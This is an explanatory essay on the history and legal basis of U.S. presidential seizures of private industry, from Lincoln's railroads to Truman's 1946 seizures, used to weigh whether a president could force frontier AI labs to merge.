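# Presidential seizure of private industry, the 1952 steel ruling, and whether a president could force AI labs to merge

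## What a seizure is, and why it bears on merging AI labs

A presidential seizure of industry is a federal takeover of a private business on the president's order, usually during a war or a strike, to keep the business running. American presidents have seized railroads, telegraph lines, coal mines and arms plants. Some acted under a law passed by Congress, and others claimed the power from the Constitution alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer that President Harry Truman could not seize the nation's steel mills on his own authority. Lawyers still use the terms of that case to argue about presidential power, and they would use them again if a president tried to push the leading artificial intelligence companies into a single organization, an idea with some support among people who worry about AI.

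### Seizure and its neighbors

Headline writers tend to use "nationalization" for every kind of takeover. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 article in the Cairo Review, reasonably argues that the word obscures about as much as it explains. The differences between takeovers matter because a law that permits one kind may not permit another.

In a seizure, the government takes possession of a business and runs it, usually temporarily and often through its existing managers, while the owners keep title. In May 1943, the Secretary of the Interior seized most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike and made the mine officials agree to run them as government agents, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's account in United States v. Pewee Coal Co. (1951).

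A requisition is narrower than a seizure because the government takes only particular goods, equipment or buildings for its own use, and pays for them. Between 1919 and 1921, for example, the government took more than 60,000 tons of coal from one company for the Navy under a wartime statute called the Lever Act, which led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. New River Collieries Company* (1923).

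Condemnation is the formal use of eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays. Officials file a petition in court with a "declaration of taking," and the government may take possession as soon as the declaration is filed. It ends up owning the property, which is usually land. For instance, the Secretary of Transportation can condemn land for an interstate highway when a state asks for it and cannot get the land itself in time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023).

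Nationalization makes the government the lasting owner of a company or industry. Kirka (2026) reported in *‘British Steel now belongs to the British people’* that Britain nationalized British Steel in July 2026, after the Chinese owner moved to shut the company's blast furnaces.

The fifteen months before that show how far control can go without ownership. In April 2025 Parliament passed an emergency act on steel in one Saturday. According to Marshall, Reilly and Evans (2025), in *UK passes emergency legislation to authorize “public interest” directions*, the act let ministers tell a steelmaker how to use its furnaces, which officers to appoint and what contracts to sign. If the company refused, ministers could step in and do anything a director could do. But the act gave them no power to buy the company, so they went back to Parliament for that. In *New legislation gives government power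 to bring British Steel into public ownership* (2026), the UK government promised that ministers would decide nothing until the new bill became law, and then only if the case met a public interest test. The bill received royal assent on July 15 and the company entered public ownership on July 16, according to Railway Pro's *British Steel enters public ownership to safeguard UK steel industry*.

A forced merger is a government order that rival companies combine their control, assets and staff in one organization. It need not involve public ownership. Britain's *Railways Act 1921* grouped most of the country's roughly 120 railway companies into four large ones that stayed in private hands. A tribunal was to set terms for any company that had not agreed to a merger scheme by 1923.

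The closest American parallel is Conrail. Six major northeastern railroads went bankrupt between 1967 and 1972. According to Conrail's own short history, Congress then created a new company, a planning body picked the lines to transfer to it, and Congress approved the plan by statute in February 1976. The government sold Conrail to the public in 1987 for $1.9 billion. Those railroads had already failed, so the episode is a weak guide to merging viable companies that would rather stay separate. In both countries, the legislature ordered the combination.

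### Where a president's power comes from

Any presidential power to seize companies or force them to merge would have to come from Article II of the Constitution or from a statute passed by Congress. Article II gives the president the "executive Power," the command of the armed forces, and the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Lawyers use the term "inherent power" for authority that a president claims from the Constitution alone. Congress can grant much more power by statute. The Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, authorizes the president to make companies fill defense contracts ahead of their other work.

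An executive order is a written directive through which a president uses such power, and it adds no power of its own. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, treats it as settled law that an order has legal effect only if its authority comes from Article II of the Constitution or from Congress. The same rule governs proclamations and memoranda. In 2008 the Supreme Court gave no effect to a presidential memorandum meant to carry out a ruling of the International Court of Justice, because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given the president the power to do so.

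Within those limits, an executive order can do a lot. Truman used one to desegregate the armed forces in 1948, and could cite his authority as commander in chief. Orders that affect private companies are harder to justify under the president's constitutional powers, and Richards notes that few domestic orders rest on the Constitution alone. When President Donald Trump ordered federal officials in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic, he relied on the Defense Production Act.

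Executive orders are also easy to undo. A later president can generally revoke one, and Congress can cancel the effect of any order that rests on power Congress delegated. (Congress can also ratify an order after the fact. In 1997 the Supreme Court found that it had done so for a 1923 order creating an oil reserve in Alaska, whether or not the president had the authority to issue the order at the time.) But a merger would probably outlast the order behind it, because revoking the order would not restore the separate companies once they had pooled their staff and technical secrets.

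### What an owner can ask of a court

An owner who thinks the president had no authority will ask for an injunction, which the Congressional Research Service explains is a judge's order to do a particular thing or refrain from doing it. The owner normally sues the officials who have to carry out the president's directive. The Sawyer named in the steel case, for example, was Truman's Secretary of Commerce.

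The Supreme Court narrowed this remedy in June 2025. An injunction may now go no further than necessary to give complete relief to the parties in the case, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. CASA, Inc. and Nationwide Injunctions During the Second Trump Administration* explains. This makes it harder to block a policy nationwide, but it would matter much less to a handful of large companies, since each could sue for itself.

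An owner whose property is seized can also seek compensation. Under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, private property shall not "be taken for public use, without just compensation." Courts read "public use" broadly. In Kelo v. City of New London (2005), a five-justice majority let a city take private land and transfer it to another private party under a plan to revive the local economy, though the Court warned that it would view one-off transfers outside such a plan with suspicion. "Just compensation" generally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The government usually owes nothing for indirect losses, but there are exceptions. After the government took over a laundry plant during the Second World War, the Court made it pay for the customers the business had lost.

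Compensation is hard to calculate when a seizure is temporary. Pewee Coal's mine had an operating loss of $36,128.96 between May and October 1943, while the government held it. Every justice of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that a taking had occurred, but the company received only $2,241.26, the part of the loss that a lower court had attributed to government operation. Four justices reasoned that a government that takes over a business becomes its proprietor and so bears its losses unless the parties agree otherwise. Justice Stanley Reed cast the fifth vote for the award but rejected that reasoning, which he thought would be disastrous if a seized business had long been losing money.

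A president who offers full price for a company still has to show a legal source for the power to take it. The Takings Clause requires the government to pay for property it takes, but does not itself authorize the taking. The Congressional Research Service points out that the government can use eminent domain only alongside some other legitimate exercise of its authority, and that it generally does so under a statute. Challenges to the government's authority and large claims for compensation also tend to go to different courts. The compensation claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money for a taking but generally cannot order the government to stop.

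### The frontier AI labs

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models. When The Cairo Review considers a sudden American takeover, it names four: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI arm; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Google DeepMind is part of a much larger corporation, and someone would have to separate it from that corporation before merging it with the other labs.

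An AI lab's most valuable property may be its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so the government could gain the use of it by taking a copy and leaving the original with the company. The company might still be owed money. Justia's *Just Compensation* notes that the Takings Clause protects intangible as well as tangible property, and in a 1984 case about pesticides the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property. A company had given its trade secrets to the government under a promise of confidentiality, and the Court held that disclosing them would be a taking. Secret weights look similar, although a copy that stayed inside the government would destroy less of their value than publication would.

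A president who took over a lab would not automatically get the compute, meaning the chips and data centers used to train and run its models, because much of it belongs to someone else. The labs rely heavily on a few very large cloud providers. According to The Cairo Review, effective control over the release of models will probably involve labs, cloud providers and government together.

Seizing a lab would also not give the government ownership of its staff. In 1943 the government could post placards reading "United States Property!" at the mines, but it still had to appeal to the miners to dig coal as a public duty. Researchers can resign, and they may be harder to replace than miners were. Writing about China, The Cairo Review warns that a nationalized lab that lost its best people could fall behind even with privileged access to the state's computers. The same risk seems to apply to an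 American lab.

The case for merging the labs into one supervised organization starts with how dangerous their models might be. In 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at finding weaknesses in software, and gave only selected organizations access. An article in The Cairo Review argues that a lab that does this has already conceded the main premise of state control, which is that some capabilities are too consequential to treat as ordinary product launches. The article does not call for a merger, and expects the labs to stay in private hands under tighter government oversight. Supporters of a merger also argue that labs racing one another have a reason to skimp on safety work, and that every extra lab is another place from which a thief could steal dangerous weights. They say a single organization could slow down without losing ground to a domestic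 rival, and the government would have only one place to inspect. Opponents reply that a merger would also give very few people an enormous amount of power.

Could a president who wanted the frontier AI labs merged legally order them into one supervised organization without waiting for Congress to pass a new law? Such an order would have to do more than the mine seizure of 1943 did. Pewee Coal remained a separate company throughout, and the government's possession of its mine ended in October. A merger would combine the labs, with no obvious end date.

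## Railroads, telegraphs and arms plants, 1861 to 1920

The federal government began taking over private railroads and telegraph lines in the first weeks of the Civil War, before any statute authorized it. In April 1861 southern sympathizers wrecked track and wires around Washington, cutting the capital's links to the North. On April 27 the Secretary of War put Thomas A. Scott, a railroad executive, in charge of the railroads and telegraph lines between Washington and Annapolis, Maryland. Troops guarded the lines while crews repaired them. In a table of presidential seizures compiled for the 1952 steel case, Justice Felix Frankfurter of the U.S. Supreme Court listed "None" as the legal authority cited for this takeover.

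Nine months later, Congress supplied the authority in *An Act to authorize the President of the United States*, which became law on January 31, 1862. The act let Lincoln take any or all of the country's railroad and telegraph lines whenever he judged that public safety required it. He could write rules for their use, extend and repair them, and put their officers and employees under military control. In districts where the rebels were too strong for the ordinary courts, a court-martial could sentence anyone who interfered with the lines to death. The president would appoint three commissioners, with the Senate's consent, to determine what the government owed each company, and Congress would make the final decision on their awards.

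Lincoln used the act quickly. His *Executive Order* of February 11, 1862 made D. C. McCallum military director of railroads, with power to take whatever engines and cars the army needed. Two weeks later Lincoln took all the telegraph lines "by virtue of the act of Congress" and banned unauthorized messages about military operations. He took the railroads on May 25. According to The Burlington Weekly Hawk-Eye's *Seizure of Railroads*, printed that week, the companies had to stand ready to carry troops and munitions "to the exclusion of all other business." The order stayed in force until August 1865. In practice, the northern companies mostly kept running their own trains and gave the army priority, and the government did not combine competing lines.

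The takeover of April 1861 is debatable evidence that a president can act alone. Frankfurter gave it little weight in the steel case, writing that Lincoln had seized railroads in territory where fighting had already interrupted troop movements to the capital, and that Congress had ratified the order. The 1862 act covers only what the president may do from then on, so Frankfurter may have been thinking of an August 1861 law in which Congress approved Lincoln's early military orders as a group. Either way, the 1861 takeover covered a short stretch of line in a war zone, and the national takeovers came only after Congress had acted.

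### The two statutes of 1916

To prepare for war, Congress passed two provisions in 1916, while the United States was still neutral. President Woodrow Wilson relied on both after the country entered World War I in April 1917.

The first was section 120 of the National Defense Act of June 3, 1916, which dealt with factories. It applied in wartime or when war was imminent. The government could place a compulsory order with any plant that made military supplies, or that the Secretary of War thought its owner could readily convert to making them. The order went ahead of the plant's other business. If the owner refused to give it precedence or refused to fill it, the president could seize the plant and have the Army's Ordnance Department run it, paying "fair and just" compensation. An owner who filled the order kept the factory. (Congress reused this design in the Selective Service Act of 1948.)

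The second was a provision in the Army appropriations act of August 29, 1916. It let the president, acting through the Secretary of War, take and use all or part of any transportation system in wartime, whether or not the owner had refused a government request. The provision had no expiry date, and President Truman used it to seize the railroads in 1950.

Congress passed more seizure laws once the country was at war. By the summer of 1918 these laws covered shipyards, food plants, mines, coal dealers who ignored federal prices, and street railways that carried shipyard workers to their jobs. Frankfurter counted at least 16 times between 1916 and 1952 when Congress specifically provided for seizures, and found that it attached limits or safeguards every time.

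### Smith & Wesson

In 1918 the government seized Smith & Wesson, a gun maker in Springfield, Massachusetts, over its refusal to accept a National War Labor Board ruling on how it treated its workers. The board handled wartime labor disputes. *Smith & Wesson Enter a Protest*, a newspaper report of August 30, 1918, said the company told the board and the Secretary of War that it would not comply, pointed to its record of labor peace, and called the board's method of dealing with employees "fantastic."

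The War Department's requisition order is dated the next day. The government took the plant on September 13, and a government corporation, the National Operating Company, ran it until January 31, 1919. During that time the plant stopped discriminating against union members. Wilson was just as hard on workers who defied the board. The New Zealand Herald's *Disloyal Strikers* (1918) reported the seizure and quoted him calling a strike against one of the board's awards disloyal and dishonorable.

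The seizure fits section 120 loosely. The section punished owners who refused an order for goods, whereas Smith & Wesson had refused a labor ruling. The requisition order cited only the "Constitution and laws." During the Second World War, Attorney General Francis Biddle argued that none of the First World War statutes covered the seizure, and that it was therefore a precedent for inherent presidential power. Justice Frankfurter disagreed in a footnote to the steel ruling, citing a War Department letter of April 1919 as evidence that the officers who took the plant believed they were acting under a statute. That seems a fair answer to Biddle, because a president who thinks Congress has authorized a seizure is not claiming inherent power. But it doesn't settle whether the statute covered the seizure.

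Two less famous cases show section 120's sequence more clearly. The Federal Enameling & Stamping Company in Pennsylvania and the Mosler Safe Company in Ohio both failed to fill compulsory orders, and the government took both plants in September 1918. It returned Federal Enameling's plant in December and Mosler's in February 1919.

In some cases the government put one private company's property under another's management, but only plant by plant and for the length of the emergency. Liberty Ordnance of Bridgeport, Connecticut, had run short of money and failed to deliver 75-millimeter guns. The War Department seized its works in January 1918 and had the American Can Company operate them. It also took a carpet maker's premises in Lowell, Massachusetts, so that a cartridge company could use them.

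### One national railroad

The federal takeover of the railroads is the closest thing in American history to a presidential order merging an industry. For 26 months, the government ran competing railroad companies as a single system.

When the United States entered the war in April 1917, the railroads first tried to coordinate voluntarily, with little success. Each still had its own revenue to protect, and federal law had banned railroads from pooling freight since 1887. By December, freight was jammed in the East and the unions wanted more pay. Wilson issued a proclamation on December 26 and took possession of the railroads two days later. He cited the August 1916 provision, the two declarations of war and "all other powers thereto me enabling." He acted through the Secretary of War, as the 1916 provision required, and then assigned the railroads' operation to William G. McAdoo, the Treasury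 Secretary, as Director General of Railroads.

The railroads McAdoo received had 397,014 miles of track at the end of 1916, according to his *Report to the President* (1918). The 2,905 companies that owned or controlled them employed about 1.7 million people and had about $19.6 billion in stocks and bonds outstanding. Only 185 of these companies operated major systems with revenue of at least $1 million a year, and about half were small lines built to serve a particular factory or industry. McAdoo soon released some of the small lines as unnecessary to the war.

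McAdoo then began separating the railroads from the companies that owned them. He divided the network into seven regions, each under a director with long experience as a railroad executive. Every regional director and federal manager had to cut all ties with his old company. Officers who stayed with the companies could look after stockholders and creditors, but McAdoo told them they had "no function to perform" in running the trains. His reason was that "no man can serve two masters." Many railroad executives chose to work for the government.

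McAdoo's regions divided some companies' networks. He put the Pennsylvania Railroad's tracks east of the Ohio River in one region and those west of it in another, and did the same with the Baltimore & Ohio. He wanted fast through traffic between Chicago and the East to use the more northerly routes, which would free the lines around Pittsburgh for the large volume of freight that started there. In peacetime, the Pennsylvania would probably not have sent its best traffic to the New York Central, but under McAdoo its consent was not needed.

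His report has the heading "the abandonment of competition." The government consolidated ticket offices and terminals, cut passenger trains it thought unnecessary, shortened freight routes, and began standardizing locomotives and freight cars. It also ended the daily rent railroads charged one another for cars, which made sense once all the cars were in effect one fleet.

Congress settled the owners' compensation nearly three months after the takeover. The Federal Control Act of March 21, 1918 authorized the government to pay each company an annual rent of up to its average operating income over the three years that ended on June 30, 1917. Wilson had already offered payment on that basis in his proclamation. Rent for the whole industry came to roughly $900 million a year. The rent probably did as much as the seizure itself to make pooling work, because a company's rent did not fall when McAdoo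 sent its traffic over a competitor's line. The government carried the financial risk. Wages and other costs rose faster than the rates it charged, and federal control cost taxpayers more than $1 billion.

The same act let the government keep the railroads for no more than 21 months after the peace treaty was ratified. McAdoo asked for five more years to give unified operation a fair test in peacetime, but Congress refused. Wilson returned the lines on March 1, 1920, under the Transportation Act, which Congress had passed the month before. In that law, Congress asked the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, for a plan to consolidate the railroads into a limited number of systems. But it left the companies free to decide whether to merge, even though the government had just run the whole industry as a single system.

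### The wires

Congress authorized the telephone and telegraph takeover in a joint resolution of July 16, 1918. The resolution let the president take any telegraph, telephone, cable or radio system for the rest of the war if he thought national security required it. The president would set the compensation, and an owner who thought it too low could take 75 percent of the amount and sue for the rest.

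Within a week, Wilson issued *A Proclamation* (1918), dated July 22, which took over every telegraph and telephone system in the country as of midnight on July 31 and gave control of them to the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson. The Hawera & Normanby Star's *America* (1918) put the total at about 22 million miles of telephone wire and 2.8 million miles of telegraph wire. Labor trouble in the telegraph industry was one reason for the takeover. Another was that Burleson had wanted the telephone in the Post Office, on the European model, since well before the war, according to Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office, America Tried That*.

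At first little changed for the companies. Under the proclamation, their managers were to keep operating as usual, under the companies' own names, and keep paying regular dividends until Burleson ordered otherwise. Some companies got along well with him. A collection of documents from AT&T, the dominant telephone company, lists its compensation proposal of October 4, 1918 and Burleson's order on compensation from the next day. In December he appointed an operating board to run the telegraph and telephone systems.

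Burleson went further with the undersea cables, which Wilson took by a separate proclamation of November 2, 1918. Two of the main operators, Western Union and the Commercial Cable Company, were rivals, but Burleson wanted to run their cables together. He first offered the job of managing both to George Ward, Commercial's vice president, who refused it. In December he gave it to Newcomb Carlton, the president of Western Union. *Carlton Heads Cable Systems*, a newspaper report from that month, says the order barred Ward, Commercial's president, Clarence Mackay, and the lawyer William Cook from any part in running any cable system in the country.

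Ward called it unjust to put a competitor's president in charge of his company's cables, and said the consolidation had nothing to do with the needs of the war. The armistice was already a month old. Carlton was reluctant to take over the details of a business that might soon be competing with his again, so he asked Commercial to name one of its own people to supervise its stations. Commercial did so under protest. Carlton's problem would be much worse in a temporary combination of AI labs, because such details are most of what the labs have to protect.

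In March 1919 Burleson removed Mackay and Cook again, this time from managing Postal Telegraph's land lines, along with the secretary and the entire board of trustees. He gave the job to a telephone executive from Kansas City. According to his order, the old managers had failed to carry out his instructions, and his department said they had been slow to introduce its wage schedule and the eight-hour day. They were also fighting with him over compensation. The Postmaster General had thus combined rivals and removed executives who resisted, less than a year after Congress gave the president power over the wires.

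### What the courts did

Mackay's cable companies sued to stop the takeover. Their lawyer was Charles Evans Hughes, a former Supreme Court justice who had run against Wilson for president in 1916. He argued that Burleson had taken control of the cables five days after the armistice, that Congress had never intended this, and that the real purpose was to force government ownership. The lower courts dismissed the suits, and the Supreme Court heard the appeal in March 1919.

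In late April, *Relinquish Control of Wires* reported, Burleson recommended returning the cables to their owners, probably by May 10. The companies had their property back by the time the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on June 9, so in *Commercial Cable Co. v. Burleson* (1919) it treated their suits as moot, meaning there was nothing left for a court to stop. The companies had spent more than four months under a competitor's management without a final ruling on whether that arrangement was legal.

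The Court did reach the merits in a related case decided a week earlier. South Dakota had objected to the telephone rates that Burleson set inside the state. The justices sided with the federal government, holding that Congress had given the president the power to take over the wires and that judges could not decide a complaint about how he had used his discretion. On the same day they upheld federal control of railroad rates within a state. In both cases the Court's deference to the president relied on powers that Congress had given him by statute.

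The government next returned the telegraph and telephone companies to their owners. *Wire Systems Are in Owners Hands* reported that on June 5, 1919, Burleson ordered the companies to resume operating for their own account, but kept in place existing rates and a ban on discrimination against union members until Congress could act. Federal control formally ended on July 31.

Wilson's officials pooled the traffic of rival railroads, gave one cable company's president authority over another's cables, and dismissed managers who would not cooperate, and no court stopped them. Someone defending a forced merger today could cite this record, but Wilson had statutory authority to take the railroads and the wires before he seized either, and Congress set the terms for paying the railroads within three months of their seizure. Frankfurter concluded that all eleven of Wilson's industrial seizures rested,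 or purported to rest, on authority from Congress, and so none showed what a president may do without it. The railroad and wire companies also remained separate businesses with their own stockholders, which is why the government could hand them back.

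## Factory and mine seizures in war and in strikes, 1941 to 1951

Six months before Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt seized a North American Aviation factory in Inglewood, California, where a strike had interrupted part of the country's production of military aircraft. No statute clearly allowed the seizure. *Executive Order 8773* (1941), dated June 9, directed the Secretary of War to take possession of the plant and operate it. The order opened with the "unlimited national emergency" Roosevelt had proclaimed two weeks earlier. For legal authority, it cited the Constitution, unnamed laws, and his position as president and commander in chief. Soldiers cleared the picket lines and work resumed. Roosevelt returned the plant a little over three weeks later in *North American Aviation, Inc. Executive order* (1941), dated July 2.

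Attorney General Robert Jackson defended the seizure in a statement that the dissenters in the steel case later quoted at length. He pointed out that Congress had passed laws directing the president to equip a larger army, strengthen the navy, protect government property and send aid abroad under the Lend-Lease Act. The Constitution requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and Jackson argued that this duty left the president wide discretion over how to carry them out. He added that a commander in chief should not let his forces be paralyzed by a lack of supplies that Congress had paid for and told him to obtain.

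This argument is too broad, because almost any program that Congress funds depends on private suppliers, and Congress may well expect the president to deal with them by ordinary contract. The facts in Inglewood were much narrower. According to a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's steel ruling, North American had binding defense contracts, and the strikers were forcibly keeping workers away from machinery and materials that the government owned. The strike also broke the union's own agreement. National labor leaders approved of the seizure and the owners all but consented to it, so nobody had much reason to test it in court. Jackson wrote that footnote himself when he was a justice and no longer regarded the episode as a precedent. *Sources and Limits for Presidential Power*, a law review article that compares his writings in and out of office, finds that his principles were not always clear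 or consistent.

In response to the seizure, Senator Tom Connally of Texas proposed a law letting the president seize any plant where a stoppage would unduly hold up the defense effort. Supporters did not suggest that the bill would add to the president's powers, and some opponents called it unnecessary because he already had the power. It did not pass that session. Roosevelt seized two more companies before the United States entered the war. He took Federal Shipbuilding in August and Air Associates, a New Jersey maker of aircraft parts, in October.

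### The seizure laws of 1940 and 1943

Congress had already passed one seizure law by then. Section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940, the country's first peacetime draft law, revived the compulsory factory orders of 1916 and again made seizure the penalty for owners who refused. Roosevelt wanted some control over how his departments used this power. In a letter archived by The American Presidency Project, he told one of his secretaries to send every proposed mandatory order, with the reasons for it, to a defense advisory commission for review.

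Section 9 fit strikes poorly, because an owner whose workers have walked out has not refused an order. After Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt called a conference of labor and business leaders, who agreed that there should be no strikes or lockouts during the war. In January 1942 he created the National War Labor Board to settle disputes. But the board could not enforce its rulings, which a federal appeals court described as "at most, advisory." When a company or a union defied the board, the president's strongest response was to seize the business. Between the declaration of war and June 1943 he seized five industrial companies this way, and then most of the nation's coal mines.

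The War Labor Disputes Act of June 25, 1943, or Smith-Connally Act, gave Roosevelt a statute written for seizing plants in labor disputes. Congress passed it over his veto, largely out of anger at the coal strikes. Section 3 amended the 1940 law so that the president could seize a "plant, mine, or facility" equipped to make or mine anything the war effort required or could use. The government no longer had to place an order first. The president had to investigate, and then find and proclaim that a labor dispute had interrupted the plant's operation, that the interruption would unduly impede the war effort, and that a seizure was necessary to keep the plant running.

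The act also required the government to return a plant within sixty days of restoring its earlier productive efficiency. Employment terms had to stay as they were at the takeover unless the War Labor Board approved a change. The act made it a crime to organize a strike in a seized plant. James Carey of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of unions, had told senators that an earlier version of the bill would create a "Government-sponsored strike breaking agency." According to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*, industrialists and politicians were largely unhappy with the law too.

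The act's sponsors seem to have seen it as confirming a power the president already had. Connally, whose bill supplied the seizure provisions, said the purpose was to "let the country know that the Congress is squarely behind the President." When Senator Millard Tydings offered an amendment to validate the earlier coal seizure, the sponsors opposed it because it would cast doubt on that seizure, and the Senate voted it down. The vote is fairly good evidence that many senators thought Roosevelt had acted lawfully, but weaker evidence for an unlimited presidential power, since the same law attached conditions and a time limit that would mean little if a president could ignore them.

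The power to make new seizures under the act ended on December 31, 1946, when President Harry Truman proclaimed that hostilities were over. The government could go on operating plants it already held until June 30, 1947.

### How a seizure worked

A seizure usually began with an executive order that stated the president's findings and put one department in charge. The Truman Library's *Executive Order 9593* shows the standard wording. It cites the Constitution and the amended section 9, then directs the Secretary of War to take possession of the Springfield Plywood Corporation's plants "through and with the aid of any persons or instrumentalities" he chooses. The Interior Department took coal mines, and the Navy took shipyards. In October 1945, after Japan had surrendered, the Navy also took the oil refineries and pipelines listed in the Truman Library's *Executive Order 9639*.

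The department rarely had people who could run a refinery or a plywood mill, so it generally kept the existing managers and sent a small staff to supervise them. Some orders were more specific. Roosevelt's *Executive Order 8868* (1941), on Federal Shipbuilding, required the Navy to employ a competent civilian adviser on industrial relations, and his *Executive Order 8928* (1941), on Air Associates, expressly permitted the use of troops.

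The government then tried to restart production on the terms that the War Labor Board had recommended. If the employer had defied the board, the government could impose those terms. If the union had defied it, officials appealed to the workers' patriotism and, after June 1943, could threaten union leaders with prosecution. Income and expenses usually stayed with the company, so the question of losses did not reach the Supreme Court until 1951.

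The orders also set the terms on which an owner would get its property back. Roosevelt promised to return Air Associates as soon as national defense no longer required government control. His order on Federal Shipbuilding was stricter, requiring him first to determine that the yard would be "privately operated in a manner consistent with the needs of national defense." An owner could meet that condition only by changing how it behaved, so a temporary seizure could have effects long after it ended.

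Some owners sued. In *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau* (1944), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, a radio tube maker challenged an order that found only a "threatened interruption" of its work, although the 1943 act referred to an actual interruption. The judge let the seizure stand.

### How many, and on what authority

Justice Felix Frankfurter classified the early seizures by legal basis in his opinion in the steel case. He counted twelve by Roosevelt before the 1943 act became law. Existing statutes authorized three, and six others had no such statute but came after Congress had declared war. Roosevelt made the remaining three, of North American Aviation, Federal Shipbuilding and Air Associates, in 1941, without a strike-seizure statute and before Congress had declared war.

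Seizures became much more common after June 1943. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) counts more than four dozen in labor disputes during the Second World War. The Independent Institute, a think tank, puts Truman's total at 28 between April 1945 and August 1946, some of which covered entire industries. The two periods overlap by several months, so the figures can't be added together. The standard scholarly work, *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes* (Blackman, 1967), includes a list of such seizures. That list is narrower than Frankfurter's table, which also includes plants that presidents seized for other reasons.

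Most of the seizure orders from mid-1943 to 1946 cited the amended section 9, although the large totals make seizure look like an ordinary presidential tool and the Independent Institute suggests that it had become second nature to Truman by 1952. Roosevelt's first two years of seizures provide at most nine examples of a president acting without a statute, and only three if a declared war gives the president extra power.

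### Montgomery Ward

Montgomery Ward tested how far the 1943 act reached, because the company was mainly a retailer. It sold clothes, furniture, hardware and farm supplies to about 30 million customers through 640 department stores, nine mail-order houses and 190 catalog offices, with annual sales of $600 million. Manufacturing was a small part of its business. It had three factories, and part of the output of one was carburetors, propellers and gun mounts for military aircraft.

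Montgomery Ward's chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions and the New Deal. In 1942 he refused to accept a labor agreement devised by the War Labor Board unless the president personally ordered him to, and Roosevelt did. A year later he refused to renew the contract or obey the board at all. His lawyers argued that the company's main business had nothing to do with the war, although the company had repeatedly promoted itself as essential to the war effort and had obtained tens of thousands of priority ratings for scarce materials.

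The union at the Chicago warehouse went on strike on April 12, 1944. Attorney General Francis Biddle advised Roosevelt that the 1943 act authorized a seizure, though he did not examine its wording closely. He also argued that in wartime the president's constitutional powers, taken together, allowed reasonable steps against labor disturbances that seriously threatened the war. Biddle reasoned that modern war needs a stable civilian economy, so even a mail-order business could matter. He concluded that the statute and the Constitution supported the seizure, separately or together.

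Roosevelt signed the order on April 25, citing "the Constitution and laws" but no particular statute. The following month he seized the company's aircraft-parts factory in Springfield, Illinois, under an order that named section 9 and is also held by The American Presidency Project. The different wording suggests that his lawyers were less sure the act covered the Chicago business, despite what Biddle had written.

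Secretary of War Henry Stimson had begged Roosevelt not to send soldiers "to sell women's panties over the counter of a store." Roosevelt gave the job to the Commerce Department, but troops came anyway. When Avery refused to leave his office on April 27, Biddle had two soldiers carry him out of the building. A photograph of the removal ran on front pages across the country, and a Gallup poll found that about 60 percent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake. Avery kept managing much of the company by telephone. The government left in less than two weeks, after an election decided who would represent the Chicago workers.

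Avery kept defying the board, and in December another strike broke out at his Detroit stores. Roosevelt then ordered the Army to seize company properties in nine cities. In a statement archived by The American Presidency Project, he condemned "strikes by employers against their Government" and warned that workers in critical war plants might walk out in sympathy. This time the government went to court on the day of the takeover, December 28, and asked a judge to declare the seizure lawful.

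The government lost at first. In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), Judge Philip Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois thought the 1943 act was constitutional but did not cover a retailer, because it applied to facilities equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining." Sullivan consulted several dictionaries and found none in which production included distribution. Congress had used broader language in the act's provisions on strike notices, so he concluded that it had deliberately chosen narrower words for seizures.

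Sullivan then considered whether the president could act without the statute. He accepted that a commander in chief has emergency powers, and cited the 1943 coal seizure and Lincoln's 1861 takeover of the railroads. But outside a theater of war, he wrote, the danger had to be immediate and too urgent for Congress to deal with. A president might take a particular railroad because troops had to move on it, but would need authorization from Congress to take every railroad just because war had begun. A labor dispute that might someday affect Montgomery Ward's deliveries fell well short of an emergency. A president who wanted to use inherent power on several AI labs at once would face the same objection, and would need an emergency that involved all of them.

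The federal appeals court in Chicago reversed Sullivan by a divided vote. According to Waxman and Weitzman, the majority held that "production" included handling and transporting goods, which brought the company under the act. The court did not have to decide Biddle's constitutional argument, though it cited earlier cases on emergency powers with approval. Sullivan's reading seems closer to ordinary English, but the appeals court's was closer to how a wartime economy works, since farmers could not use tractor parts until someone delivered them.

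The company appealed to the Supreme Court. Officials returned the properties at 11:59 p.m. on October 18, 1945, the day before the government filed its response. On November 5, in *Montgomery Ward & Co., Inc. v. United States* (1945), the Court vacated the appeals court's judgment and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case as moot. The first seizure had ended similarly, when the government gave up the property while the district court was still considering the case. The same thing had happened to the cable companies in 1919. The Army held the nine cities' properties for almost ten months. It kept them for months after Sullivan ruled against it because he had dismissed the government's suit without ordering the soldiers out.

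Waxman and Weitzman think the government would probably have won in the Supreme Court on the statute, but the dismissal left no binding ruling on either the statutory or the constitutional question. In 1952 Truman's lawyers copied much of their constitutional argument almost word for word from the Montgomery Ward briefs.

### Coal and railroads in 1946

The largest strikes came after the war, when unions no longer felt bound by the no-strike pledge. The 1943 act was still in force, and in May 1946 Truman seized the railroads and the soft-coal mines within a few days of each other.

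Seizing the railroads did not stop the strike. The engineers and trainmen walked out on May 23, although the government was nominally their employer. Two days later Truman asked Congress for power to draft strikers into the Army, and learned during his speech that the unions had settled. The House passed his bill that evening, 306 to 13. The Senate took longer and rejected the draft provision, 70 to 13.

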